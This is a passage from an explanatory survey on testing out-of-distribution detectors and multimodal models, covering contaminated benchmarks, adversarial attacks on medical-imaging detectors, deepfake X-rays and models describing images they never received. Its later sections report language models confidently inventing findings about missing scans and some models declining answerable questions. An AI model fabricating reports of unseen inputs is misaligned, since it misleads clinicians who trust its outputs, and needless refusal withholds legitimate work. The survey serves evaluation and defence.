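In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02, one of the most accurate ImageNet networks, and reported the lowest FPR95 for each foreign set. The table shows some of their results beside the contamination Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

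| Foreign set | Images with a known object | Lowest FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Cleaned samples from the eleven sets | removed | 12.2% |
| NINCO | removed | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | removed | 18.8% |

The Places result is suspiciously good. A detector that accepted every image with a known object would have an error rate of at least 59.5%. The winner's error rate was 25.3%, so it must have rejected more than half of those images, and those rejections counted as correct.

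Contamination doesn't fully explain every bad score, though. Karmacharya and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder detector accepted 83.8% of SSB-Hard. If it accepted 95% of the valid images in that set, it still accepted about 76% of the truly foreign ones.

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, whose makers also inspected every image, are the main cleaned benchmarks in use in 2026. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images for this research, names both as remedies for contamination. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested on both in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

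Researchers still use the contaminated sets alongside cleaner ones. Guglielmo and Masana used NINCO with SSB-Hard and Textures, as did *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026). Liu and colleagues, whose detector breaks objects into parts, used NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as extra tests, but their main ImageNet scores still include Places and Textures.

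### Blank images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also assembled 17 "unit tests", some new and some from earlier work. Each consists of 400 synthetic images that any good detector should reject, such as plain black ones. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

Many detectors that did well on photographs failed. Mahalanobis distance, a variant of it and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On one vision transformer, ViM accepted all the white images and 46% of the gray ones, although it did much better than softmax confidence on NINCO. On a ConvNeXt network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and gray image but only 2.8% of the images in a broader test of single colors, so using only the broader test would have hidden the fault.

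A covered lens or a failed camera produces this kind of image. A medical test set can easily include equivalents, such as a scan of an empty slide.

### Foreign images among the valid ones

Foreign images can also end up among the known classes. A recent relabeling of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs left 2,597 without a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these independently, with the help of a description from GPT-5.4, a reverse image search and examples of similar known classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed, and they left an image undecided unless everyone agreed. They found 655 foreign images, including a freshwater fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray". Another 962 showed a known class after all, and 980 remained undecided.

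The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, so they hardly affect a threshold that rejects 5% of valid images. Used as a separate test set, they are very hard. With EVA02, the lowest FPR95 on them was 65.0%, almost four times as high as on NINCO.

That figure doesn't estimate the error rate for ordinary foreign images. People had once accepted these photographs as examples of known classes, so the set consists of unusually confusing cases. Its advantage is that the foreign and valid images went through the same collection process. NINCO's foreign images come from other datasets and websites, so a detector might recognize the source instead of the subject, as the COVID-19 networks did with hospitals. The gap between 65.0% and 16.9% could come from how confusing the images are or from how they were collected.

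### Tuning on the kind of input to be tested

Developers choose the settings of many detectors using foreign examples, then usually test the detectors on other images from the same foreign dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, point out that a detector could still pass this test by learning to recognize the dataset, though not by memorizing individual images. They fitted detectors of increasing complexity and tested each one on new images from a foreign dataset used in fitting and on a foreign dataset not used in fitting. The table gives the average AUROC.

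| What the developers fit | ImageNet, familiar dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, familiar dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
| A weight for every feature | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, fitting a weight for every feature seemed to add almost ten points, but the gain was only 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the same fitting made detection of new datasets worse than it was without fitting.

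For detectors that add up weighted features, Lee and Kang derive the size of the loss. Let $d'$ be the distance between the average scores of valid and foreign inputs, in standard deviations. Then

$$d'_{\text{familiar}} - d'_{\text{new}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the shift in average features from the valid data to foreign dataset $t$, measured relative to normal variation, and $\theta_t$ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other foreign datasets. If the shift has a length of 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, the distance drops from 3 to 1.5, and AUROC drops from 98% to 86%. Useful directions differ from one dataset to another. Neither distance nor AUROC would drop if all foreign datasets shifted the features in the same direction.

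Score inflation depended more on whether the detector's inputs identified the known class an image resembled than on the number of fitted values. Lee and Kang fitted a detector to an image's distances from all the known classes, and its ImageNet score was inflated by 8.3 points. When they sorted the same distances by size, which hides the class each one belongs to, the inflation was 3.1 points.

Those experiments used everyday photographs, but the same problem can arise with artifacts. A developer might tune a detector on photographs of some inked moles and test it on photographs of others. Even though no photograph appears in both sets, the score is little evidence of how the detector would handle air bubbles.

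Tuning on a separate foreign dataset is much safer when there is little to tune. Lee and Kang chose a single constant using the benchmark's designated tuning dataset and found no inflated scores on the test sets. Their result covers only one constant in one kind of detector. Choosing a network layer is also a single choice, but it can change a detector's score far more.

A developer with no out-of-distribution examples can tune a detector on substitutes, such as random noise. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating some of the classifier's own classes as out-of-distribution. When Lee and Kang tried this on CIFAR-100, the resulting detector did worse than one that needs no tuning, and the constant chosen by tuning varied about tenfold depending on which classes they held out.

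### Test images that a model has already seen

A similar problem can arise before anyone tunes a detector, because a large model's training data may include public test images. *ICONIC-444* warns that this can inflate detection scores. The evidence is mixed. Networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet were markedly better at detecting foreign images taken from that larger set, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no clear extra advantage on the NINCO classes that overlap with the pretraining data.

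In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (June 2026), Xu, Wu and Ryu audited four open, moderate-size models that answer questions about images, using three sets of medical questions (SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD). They compared the test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, a common source of training data, and flagged any image that was extremely similar to a figure.

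The method flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images with one image encoder (the network that measures similarity) and 4.2% with a stricter one. It flagged none of the 2,000 paintings and 2,000 everyday photographs used as negative controls, which should not match. On VQA-RAD, whose images come from another source, it flagged 4.9% with the looser encoder and 0.9% with the stricter one. SLAKE's overlap is therefore much higher than VQA-RAD's with either encoder, but the paper's headline comparison of 19.8% with 0.9% uses the looser encoder for SLAKE and the stricter one for VQA-RAD.

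The real overlap shows that SLAKE resembles the training data, which makes it a poor test of unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show that the models memorized the test set. The flags covered only 20 distinct images. When Xu and colleagues looked at the pairs, 19 showed the same view of different patients, and the last might be a duplicate. The models also didn't consistently assign higher probability to the correct answers on questions about flagged images than on other questions.

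Two further methods looked for questions that were suspiciously easy for a model. The control was BLIP-2, an older general model with no documented training on medical questions. The methods flagged it too, and on SLAKE its 25 most suspicious questions were the same as those of two of the audited models. The methods had therefore probably found easy questions rather than leaked ones.

A test of question order held up better. A model that trained on a published file may predict its questions better in their original order than in a shuffled one. On a public copy of a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five medical and general models tested showed this pattern, but BLIP-2 did not. That copy is labeled "training data", so developers broke no rule by using it. Among the three main benchmarks, one model's result on SLAKE also remained after the controls. VQA-RAD showed no sign of leakage in either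 the order test or the stricter image comparison, and Xu and colleagues recommend it as the safer choice. Their recommendation concerns only leakage, not whether the questions can be answered without the image.

### Valid inputs that look unusual

A test set can have perfect labels and still favor a detector that rejects everything unfamiliar. Suppose it has 1,000 ordinary valid images and 1,000 foreign ones, and a detector accepts 950 of the valid images and 200 of the foreign ones. Its FPR95 is 20%. If we add 1,000 valid but unusual images, such as slides with pale staining, and the detector scores them just like the foreign ones, it has to accept at least 900 of them to accept 95% of all 2,000 valid images. It will then accept about 900 of the foreign images too, for an FPR95 of 90%.

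Tests that count shifted but valid images as valid expose this weakness. Liu and colleagues tested detectors on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from extreme angles, partly hidden or in clutter. Most detectors did noticeably worse, but Liu and colleagues' own detector remained competitive.

Karmacharya and colleagues use the opposite convention, treating altered photographs and artistic renditions of known classes as inputs to detect. Rejecting a drawing of a known animal is therefore an error in one kind of test and a success in the other, so a detector can't do well on both. Scores from the two kinds of test shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

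### A fuller held-out artifact test

The tests with rulers and ink kept those artifacts out of the classifier's training data. To keep them out of the detector's tuning as well, and to avoid the other faults above, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. List the artifacts and foreign materials that the system could plausibly receive. Laboratory staff and records of past accidents are good sources. Group close relatives, such as all colors of ink.
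2. Reserve whole groups for the final test. For example, developers might use folds, blur and ink, while air bubbles, threads and stray tissue stay unseen. The reserved images should also come from different slides or patients.
3. Inspect the test images by hand. Remove artifacts from the clean set and mislabeled images from the artifact set, and set doubtful cases aside. Include valid images that look unusual.
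4. Choose every setting without the reserved groups. Set the threshold on valid images alone, for instance to accept 95% of them, and freeze it. Then check on a fresh set of valid images that the detector really accepts about 95%.
5. Run the frozen detector once on the reserved groups and report each type separately. If it misses 5% of four types and 80% of a fifth, the average of 20% describes none of them. Report how many unusual valid images it rejects, and give blank images a pass mark of their own.
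6. Add real cases to the synthetic ones. Pasted threads and appended tissue provide known doses and clean copies for comparison, while real accidents include overlaps and combinations that nobody thought to simulate.

If there are only a few types of artifact, the evaluator can hold out each type in turn, tune on the others and repeat the test. The evaluator can then add different images of the held-out type to the tuning data and test again, to see how much of the score depends on having seen that type. If AUROC is 95% with air bubbles in the tuning data and 80% without them, 80% is the better guide to performance on an artifact that nobody has listed.

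## What changes when someone searches for inputs that fool the system?

Held-out artifact tests are average-case tests, which estimate how often a detector fails on images like the ones somebody happened to collect. In worst-case testing, the evaluator sets limits, such as changing no pixel by more than 3%, and then searches for any input within those limits that the system gets wrong. Irmakci and colleagues came close to average-case testing when they used random doses of bladder tissue, and close to worst-case testing when they used ten patches chosen for high attention scores.

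Finding an input that fools the system proves that a failure exists within the limits set for the search, but not how often such failures would happen by chance. If a search finds nothing, a better one might still succeed, so a system's score under attack is an upper limit on its worst-case performance.

Searching can find failures that random sampling would almost never find, because it can combine many tiny changes that all push the score the same way. Suppose a detector's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 3, although the change to the image is just as faint.

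### Three kinds of search

The evaluator can search for meaningless images that fool the system. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that networks would label with high confidence, whether or not the images resembled anything. They found static and abstract patterns that networks assigned to known classes with 99.99% confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel could use confidence to separate random noise from real digits fairly well, but this doesn't work when a search has found noise that the network labels with 99.99% confidence.

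Another kind of search starts with a real image and changes it slightly. To make a detector accept a foreign image $x$, the search looks for a change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$s(x + \delta) \ge t \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, $t$ is its threshold and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. To make the detector reject a valid image, the search pushes the score below $t$ instead. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when fog makes the road look unfamiliar. An attacker who alters the camera feed could make the foggy road pass as normal, so the car would not slow down.

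The evaluator can also search unaltered photographs for ones that fool the system. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of photographs chosen to show objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and kept only if a ResNet-50 network confidently assigned them to a known class. Because the photographs are real, nobody can dismiss them as products of digital manipulation. But the filter favors photographs that do contain a known object, which contaminates the set. It also puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage against networks that weren't used to select the images.

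### Detectors before and after an attack

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *RODEO*, tested detectors on medical scans and everyday images. Each test treated one class of image as valid and the others as foreign. On the medical scans, the attack changed each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels, raising the scores of foreign images and lowering those of valid ones. The table gives AUROC for three existing detectors and for RODEO, a detector trained on altered images.

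| Detector and scans | Before attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MSAD, brain MRI | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| PatchCore, head CT | 98.5% | 1.3% |
| Transformaly, COVID-19 scans | 91.0% | 9.1% |
| RODEO, brain MRI | 76.3% | 68.4% |
| RODEO, head CT | 87.3% | 68.6% |
| RODEO, COVID-19 scans | 79.6% | 58.3% |

The attack lowered MSAD's AUROC to 1.5%, which means it almost completely reversed MSAD's ranking of valid and foreign scans. RODEO kept most of its performance under attack but did far worse than MSAD on unaltered brain scans. Across all eleven datasets, RODEO's average fell from 83.7% to 63.5%, and two other suites of attacks gave almost the same result.

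Developers can also try to protect an existing detector without retraining the network. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) run a detector on 25 noisy copies of each image and take the median score. If the median suggests a valid image, they add a bonus that is larger when the scores agree. They tested this with CIFAR-10 as the valid images and six other datasets as out-of-distribution inputs, allowing attacks to change pixels by up to 8 brightness levels. The table shows AUROC at three levels of added noise.

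| Noise | No attack | Foreign images altered to look valid | Valid images altered to look foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% | 44.8% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% | 55.8% |

With the heaviest noise, the attack hardly lowers the score because the detector was already close to guessing. The researchers chose the middle setting, which does only slightly better than guessing under this attack. It does much better when the attack can change each pixel by at most 2 levels, with an AUROC of about 79% in either direction.

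An evaluator has to test attacks that alter valid images and attacks that alter foreign ones. PRO, an earlier detector that deliberately lowers a model's confidence in an image and measures the drop, had an AUROC of 56.0% under the first kind of attack and 10.5% under the second, so testing only the first would have missed most of the problem.

### Why the evaluator has to know how the detector works

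An attack designed for one detector may fail against another because it targets something the second detector doesn't rely on. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends adaptive attacks, which an evaluator builds after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret would make an attack harder, but the test result would then depend on the secrecy as well as the detector, and a design can leak.

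Detectors of altered images have a poor record against such attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) got past ten of them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all thirteen newer defenses it examined, although developers had already tested nearly all of them against some kind of adaptive attack. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

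One of the thirteen defenses, *The Odds are Odd* (2019), proposed adding random noise to an image and measuring how much the class scores shift, on the theory that they shift more for an altered image than for an ordinary one. It reported catching 99% of altered images with under 1% false alarms. For the larger changes that Tramèr and colleagues tested, its claimed detection rate was 71.4%.

Standard attacks produce unusual images. Some stop just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily changes the classification back. Others push the network to abnormally high confidence. The detector reacted to both, but an altered image need not have either property. When Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose class scores resembled those of ordinary ones, the detector caught 17%. When they also required the images to withstand noise, it caught none. *Are Odds Really Odd?*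 (2019) independently got past the same detector by imitating ordinary images.

That detector's developers had tried an attack that averages over the random noise, and it mostly failed. Stoica and colleagues report a similar check. Their main attacks target the plain score inside their detector, and an attack that targets the complete detector by averaging over the noise did slightly less damage. This is some evidence of robustness, but the same kind of check was misleading in 2019.

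An adaptive attack isn't always the most harmful. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector of manufacturing defects on several datasets. On one, AUROC fell from 97.7% to 76.2% under a standard attack and to 67.1% under an adaptive one. On another, the standard attack did slightly more harm, lowering AUROC from 89.5% to 61.8%, while the adaptive attack lowered it to 62.5%. An evaluator should try several attacks on each image and count a failure if any of them works.

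A detector's results on a long list of attacks may not hold for attacks that aren't on the list. The detector in *TriScore* (2026) had the best AUROC in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and network. The paper argues that steady performance across attacks matters because nobody knows in advance which attack will be used. This is a good reason to prefer it to a detector that fails badly against one of the listed attacks, but an attacker who knows its design can use an attack that wasn't tested.

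### A detector for altered medical scans

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) proposes a noise test for radiology that works much like the one from 2019, which it doesn't cite. The detector adds faint random noise to a scan, repeats this eight times and takes the median. It flags the scan if the diagnosis model's output shifts by more than twice the standard deviation seen in unaltered scans.

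The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, using four standard attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the unaltered ones. They had left out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. Leaving these out is defensible because they did no harm, but it makes the detector look better at recognizing altered images in general. For one chest X-ray model, the detection rate was 99.1% without the failed attacks and 86.1% on the full test set, which also included scans the model had misdiagnosed before any attack. The researchers also chose the noise strength by comparing results, and the best strength differed between models and attacks.

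A bigger problem is that the attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, so many of the altered scans were probably close to the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased", where noise has the most effect. Suppose a model gives a sick child's X-ray a 95% probability of pneumonia, and an attack lowers this to 48%, just low enough for a diagnosis of "healthy". If noise brings it back to 80%, the shift of 32 points is easy to detect. If the attack had lowered it to 1% and noise raised it only to 3%, the detector would probably have accepted the scan.

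Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attack can't easily survive noise, and conclude by citing "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they don't report trying to craft one. They also criticize Mahalanobis distance, the older method they compare theirs with, for being vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues did build an attack that survives noise, though against a different network and on small everyday photographs. The 94.8% is therefore the detector's success rate against attackers who don't know it is there. Its rate against attackers who do know is unknown and, judging by the earlier detector's record, could be much lower.

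### False structures in MRI scans

A search can also target the program that produces the image. To shorten an MRI scan, hospitals take fewer measurements and let software reconstruct the image. Neural networks produce clearer images than older software, but they sometimes add or remove anatomical details. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) searched for tiny changes to the raw measurements that would make a network draw a short white line in the middle of the image without changing the rest.

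They tested two networks on brain and knee scans. A basic reconstruction of the measurements looked the same before and after the change, with an average similarity of 1.00 on the SSIM index, where 1 means identical. The networks' reconstructions differed more, with average similarities between 0.68 and 0.98. These differences often spread well beyond the line. Some brain scans gained grooves that don't exist, and in some knee scans the shape of the joint changed.

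The researchers then tried to detect the false structures by comparing each network's picture with one from an older reconstruction method. Three standard measures of image quality gave almost the same range of values for altered and unaltered scans, so no threshold could reliably separate them. This happened even though the search wasn't designed to evade those measures. However, the researchers judged the pictures without radiologists, so the study doesn't show how many of the distortions would lead to a wrong diagnosis.

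Buğday and colleagues then argue that ordinary scanner noise could produce the same errors. It might, but their experiment doesn't test this, because they report no comparison with random noise of the same size. A change found by searching can have a far larger effect than a typical random one, as in the example with 10,000 pixels. They also cite theorems showing that such errors have a probability above zero, but that probability could still be negligible. Earlier studies disagree about whether these networks are less stable than the older methods.

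They expected an adaptive attack to defeat any network trained to detect the altered scans, so they didn't train one. They would prefer a certified detector, which comes with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter its decision. Unlike a failed search for such a change, the proof would show that none exists, though only within that limit.

### Fabricated X-rays

Someone who wants to deceive a hospital or an insurer can generate a fake scan instead of altering a real one. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study published in *Radiology* in March. Seventeen radiologists from six countries examined 264 X-rays, half of them real and half generated by AI. One set covered several parts of the body and used fakes made by ChatGPT, while the fakes in the other set came from RoentGen, a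 generator built for chest X-rays.

The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% of the radiologists, or seven people, said that some images looked AI-generated (Blum, 2026, *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*). About three quarters of the participants hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays. Once the radiologists knew that the set contained fakes, their average accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

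| Who judged | ChatGPT images | RoentGen chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Individual radiologists | 58% to 92% | 62% to 78% |
| Four AI models | 57% to 85% | 52% to 89% |

The AI models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which have all since been replaced by newer models. GPT-4o had generated the ChatGPT images and was the best of the four at spotting them, but it still missed some. Radiologists with more years of experience did no better than others, but specialists in bones and joints did better. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones, symmetrical lungs and unusually clean fractures.

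These figures may overstate how well people would catch a deliberate fraud. The release doesn't mention selecting the most convincing fakes, whereas a fraudster could generate many images and submit the best one. Half of the images in the study were fake, so radiologists would have less reason to suspect any particular image in a setting where fakes are rare.

A detector of out-of-distribution inputs may not help, because a good fake resembles the training data. RSNA instead recommends invisible watermarks and cryptographic signatures that the equipment attaches when the technologist takes the X-ray. The hospital can then check where a file came from without judging how it looks.

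### Does it matter if nobody is attacking?

One objection is that the worst case may never occur. Dust and stray tissue aren't placed to fool a network, and the attacks above mostly require detailed knowledge of the model and the ability to alter the file before the model processes it. Someone with that much access to a hospital's computers might find it easier to change the written report.

Some people, however, have a motive to fool the system and an easier way to do it. A claimant who sends an insurer fabricated evidence of a fracture controls the input and needs no access to anyone's network. Worst-case tests can also disprove a claim that a system ignores something. If ten patches of bladder tissue can make a prostate model report cancer in nearly every healthy patient, the model hasn't learned to ignore bladder tissue, however rarely those patches turn up. The evaluator can then collect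 more bladder slides and measure how often ordinary fragments cause the same error.

The objection applies more strongly to choosing a detector. On unaltered brain scans, MSAD separated valid images from foreign ones almost perfectly, while RODEO's AUROC was only 76.3%. A hospital that worries mainly about misfiled scans and dirty equipment would be better off with MSAD, even though a deliberate attack would defeat it. An insurer that accepts images from strangers should give more weight to the results under attack.

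## Do multimodal models notice a missing, blank or unrelated image?

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text and answers in ordinary language. Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of classes, it can reply that there is no image or that the image is the wrong one. An image can be missing or wrong without anyone attacking the system, for example when an upload fails, a file is corrupt, or a program attaches the wrong scan.

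The removal test checks how a model responds. The evaluator asks one question several times and changes only the image:

1. Supply the right image. This gives the normal answer, and shows how often the model declines when it shouldn't.
2. Supply no image. The model should reply that it has nothing to look at.
3. Supply a blank image, such as a black rectangle of the usual size. Software that checks only whether a file is attached would let this through.
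4. Supply an unrelated image, first from another field (a street scene for a question about an X-ray) and then from the same field (a different X-ray).

If the answer stays the same when the image is removed, blanked or replaced with an unrelated one, the model probably isn't using the image for that question. If the answer changes but never mentions a problem, the model is using whatever input it gets without checking that it fits the question.

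An unrelated image from the same field can test whether a model notices the mismatch only if the image lacks something the question presupposes, such as a fracture the model is asked to locate. If the question is whether a chest X-ray shows fluid, the model can answer it from another patient's chest X-ray, and nothing in the picture shows that the images were swapped.

### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

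In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University tested models without giving them an image. They use "mirage" to mean a model's confident description of an image it never received. An ordinary hallucination, by contrast, adds a false detail to the description of a real image.

Their question set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to license plates. The researchers sent each question without an image or any hint that one was missing. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither. It averaged more than 60% across models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

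The models invented specific details. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of 98 people in a crowd.

Small changes to the prompt made the problem worse. A standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. The companies' own chat apps reported a missing image more often than the same models did through the API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed this advantage. A failed upload could easily produce the same mismatch, since the surrounding software may still report an attachment. Mohammad Asadi, the study's first author, warns in Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings* (2026) that if a few files in a large batch are corrupt, the model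 may not mention it and may still return convincing answers for them.

To see which diagnoses a model invents, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, falsely saying each time that an image was attached. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common single answers, but diseases together were more common. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were all frequent. These results come from one model and one prompt, and in other cases models invented normal findings instead. GPT-5, for example, reported clear lungs on a chest X-ray that didn't exist. This could be more dangerous than a false alarm because nobody would follow up on a normal result.

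### How much accuracy remains without the images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six published benchmarks and calculated a mirage score for each model:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

A model that answers 64% of questions correctly with images and 48% without them has a mirage score of 48/64, or 75%. On average, the four models tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were toward the top of that range.

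Part of any mirage score comes from lucky guesses. Random guessing gets 20% on questions with five options, and subtracting that from both accuracies in the example gives 28/44, or 0.64. The correction matters more for yes-or-no questions, such as the 430 that the researchers took from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that scored 70% on these questions with the images would have a mirage score of 0.71 even if it guessed at random without them.

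The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy the images added. Counts elsewhere in the paper don't fit this. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 37 points. The same model's counts on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, have a similar mismatch. Perhaps these counts come from a separate run. The general finding still holds, but Gemini 3 Pro may depend on images more than the paper's main claim suggests.

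The researchers trained a small text-only language model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The small model had an advantage over the radiologists because it had studied 100,000 questions written in the same way. Its score shows that the wording of the questions gives away many of the answers, which makes the wording a shortcut, much like ink beside a mole. A high score on this benchmark, from this model or any other, therefore isn't evidence that the model can read X-rays.

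### Guessing, and cleaning the benchmark

Benchmark makers often look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, it did worse when told to guess in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

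They suggest that, when a model behaves as if an image exists, it uses patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. That may be right, but the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, and the experiment covered only one model. Either way, questions that pass a guessing check may still be answerable without the image.

In their remedy, B-Clean, each model being compared first answers the whole benchmark without images, and the evaluator deletes every question that any of them got right. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. With three models, B-Clean left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

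B-Clean deletes good questions along with bad ones. Suppose the wording of each five-option question gives no clue to the answer, and three models guess independently. The chance that at least one of them is right is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, so B-Clean would discard about half of these questions. Asking each question several times with the options shuffled, and deleting only those that a model keeps getting right, would preserve many of the good ones.

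The questions left after cleaning are also unusual. GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA but 15.4% on the cleaned version, which is below chance for questions with five options. This can happen because B-Clean removes questions whose wording points the model to the right answer and keeps those whose wording points it to a wrong one. A model that still relies on the wording will do worse than chance. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures. The scores are also comparable only among models included in the same cleaning, since adding a model changes which questions remain.

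### Answerable questions and silent models

The Stanford results show that some benchmark questions can be answered from their text alone, which is a fault in the benchmark, and that many models separately fail to mention when an image is missing. Removing those questions from the benchmark wouldn't make the models report missing images. If the questions stayed in, a model that always reported missing images could still get an inflated score by answering them from the text.

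Phantom-0 measures a flaw in the model, while the mirage score measures a flaw in the benchmark. Most of the prompts used for the mirage score required the model to choose exactly one option, so it had little room to respond that no image was provided.

Newer models have since replaced all those in the Stanford study. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models, several of them from late 2026, on 1,116 questions about laboratory images such as spectra and gels. They had removed or rewritten questions that could be answered from the text alone. When they left the images out, the models explicitly acknowledged that an image was missing in only 9.2% of cases on average. Grok 4.7 did so most often, at 51.2%, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 0.8%. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most accurate model when the images were present, so a model that reads images well may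 still fail to report a missing one.

The prompt in that test asked for an answer and didn't offer the choice of declining. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of models that use software tools to study satellite images, does count "insufficient evidence" as an answer. It is the correct one for 12 questions, which each model attempted three times. Ten models chose it in at least 30 of those 36 attempts, though the older Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. Three models appear in the published figures of both tests:

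| Model | Mentions the missing image (Han and colleagues) | Declines when evidence is insufficient (*EarthRecord*) | Wrongly declines recognition questions (*EarthRecord*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 36 of 36 | 29.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 36 of 36 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% | 35 of 36 | 4.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 almost never mentioned that an image was missing when the prompt demanded an answer, but it nearly always recognized that the evidence was insufficient when the prompt allowed it to say so. These results come from different tasks, so the prompt may not explain all of the difference, but a developer can easily add an explicit option to decline and measure the effect.

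The two GPT models may look better than Claude Opus 5.5 in the first column partly because they decline more readily in general. In *EarthRecord* they also declined many recognition questions that had an answer, typically after two or three tool calls and mostly without opening an image. An evaluator who ran only the version without images would miss this failure.

### Real images that don't fit

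A second image can mislead a model even when neither image is missing or misfiled. *Trick-or-Treat*, by Banerjee and colleagues, shows this with pairs of X-rays and photographs. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 described a person's pupils as roughly equal when it had only the photograph. It then received the same photograph with an X-ray showing a tumor at the top of the lung. Such a tumor can make one pupil shrink, and the model now reported that the right pupil was smaller.

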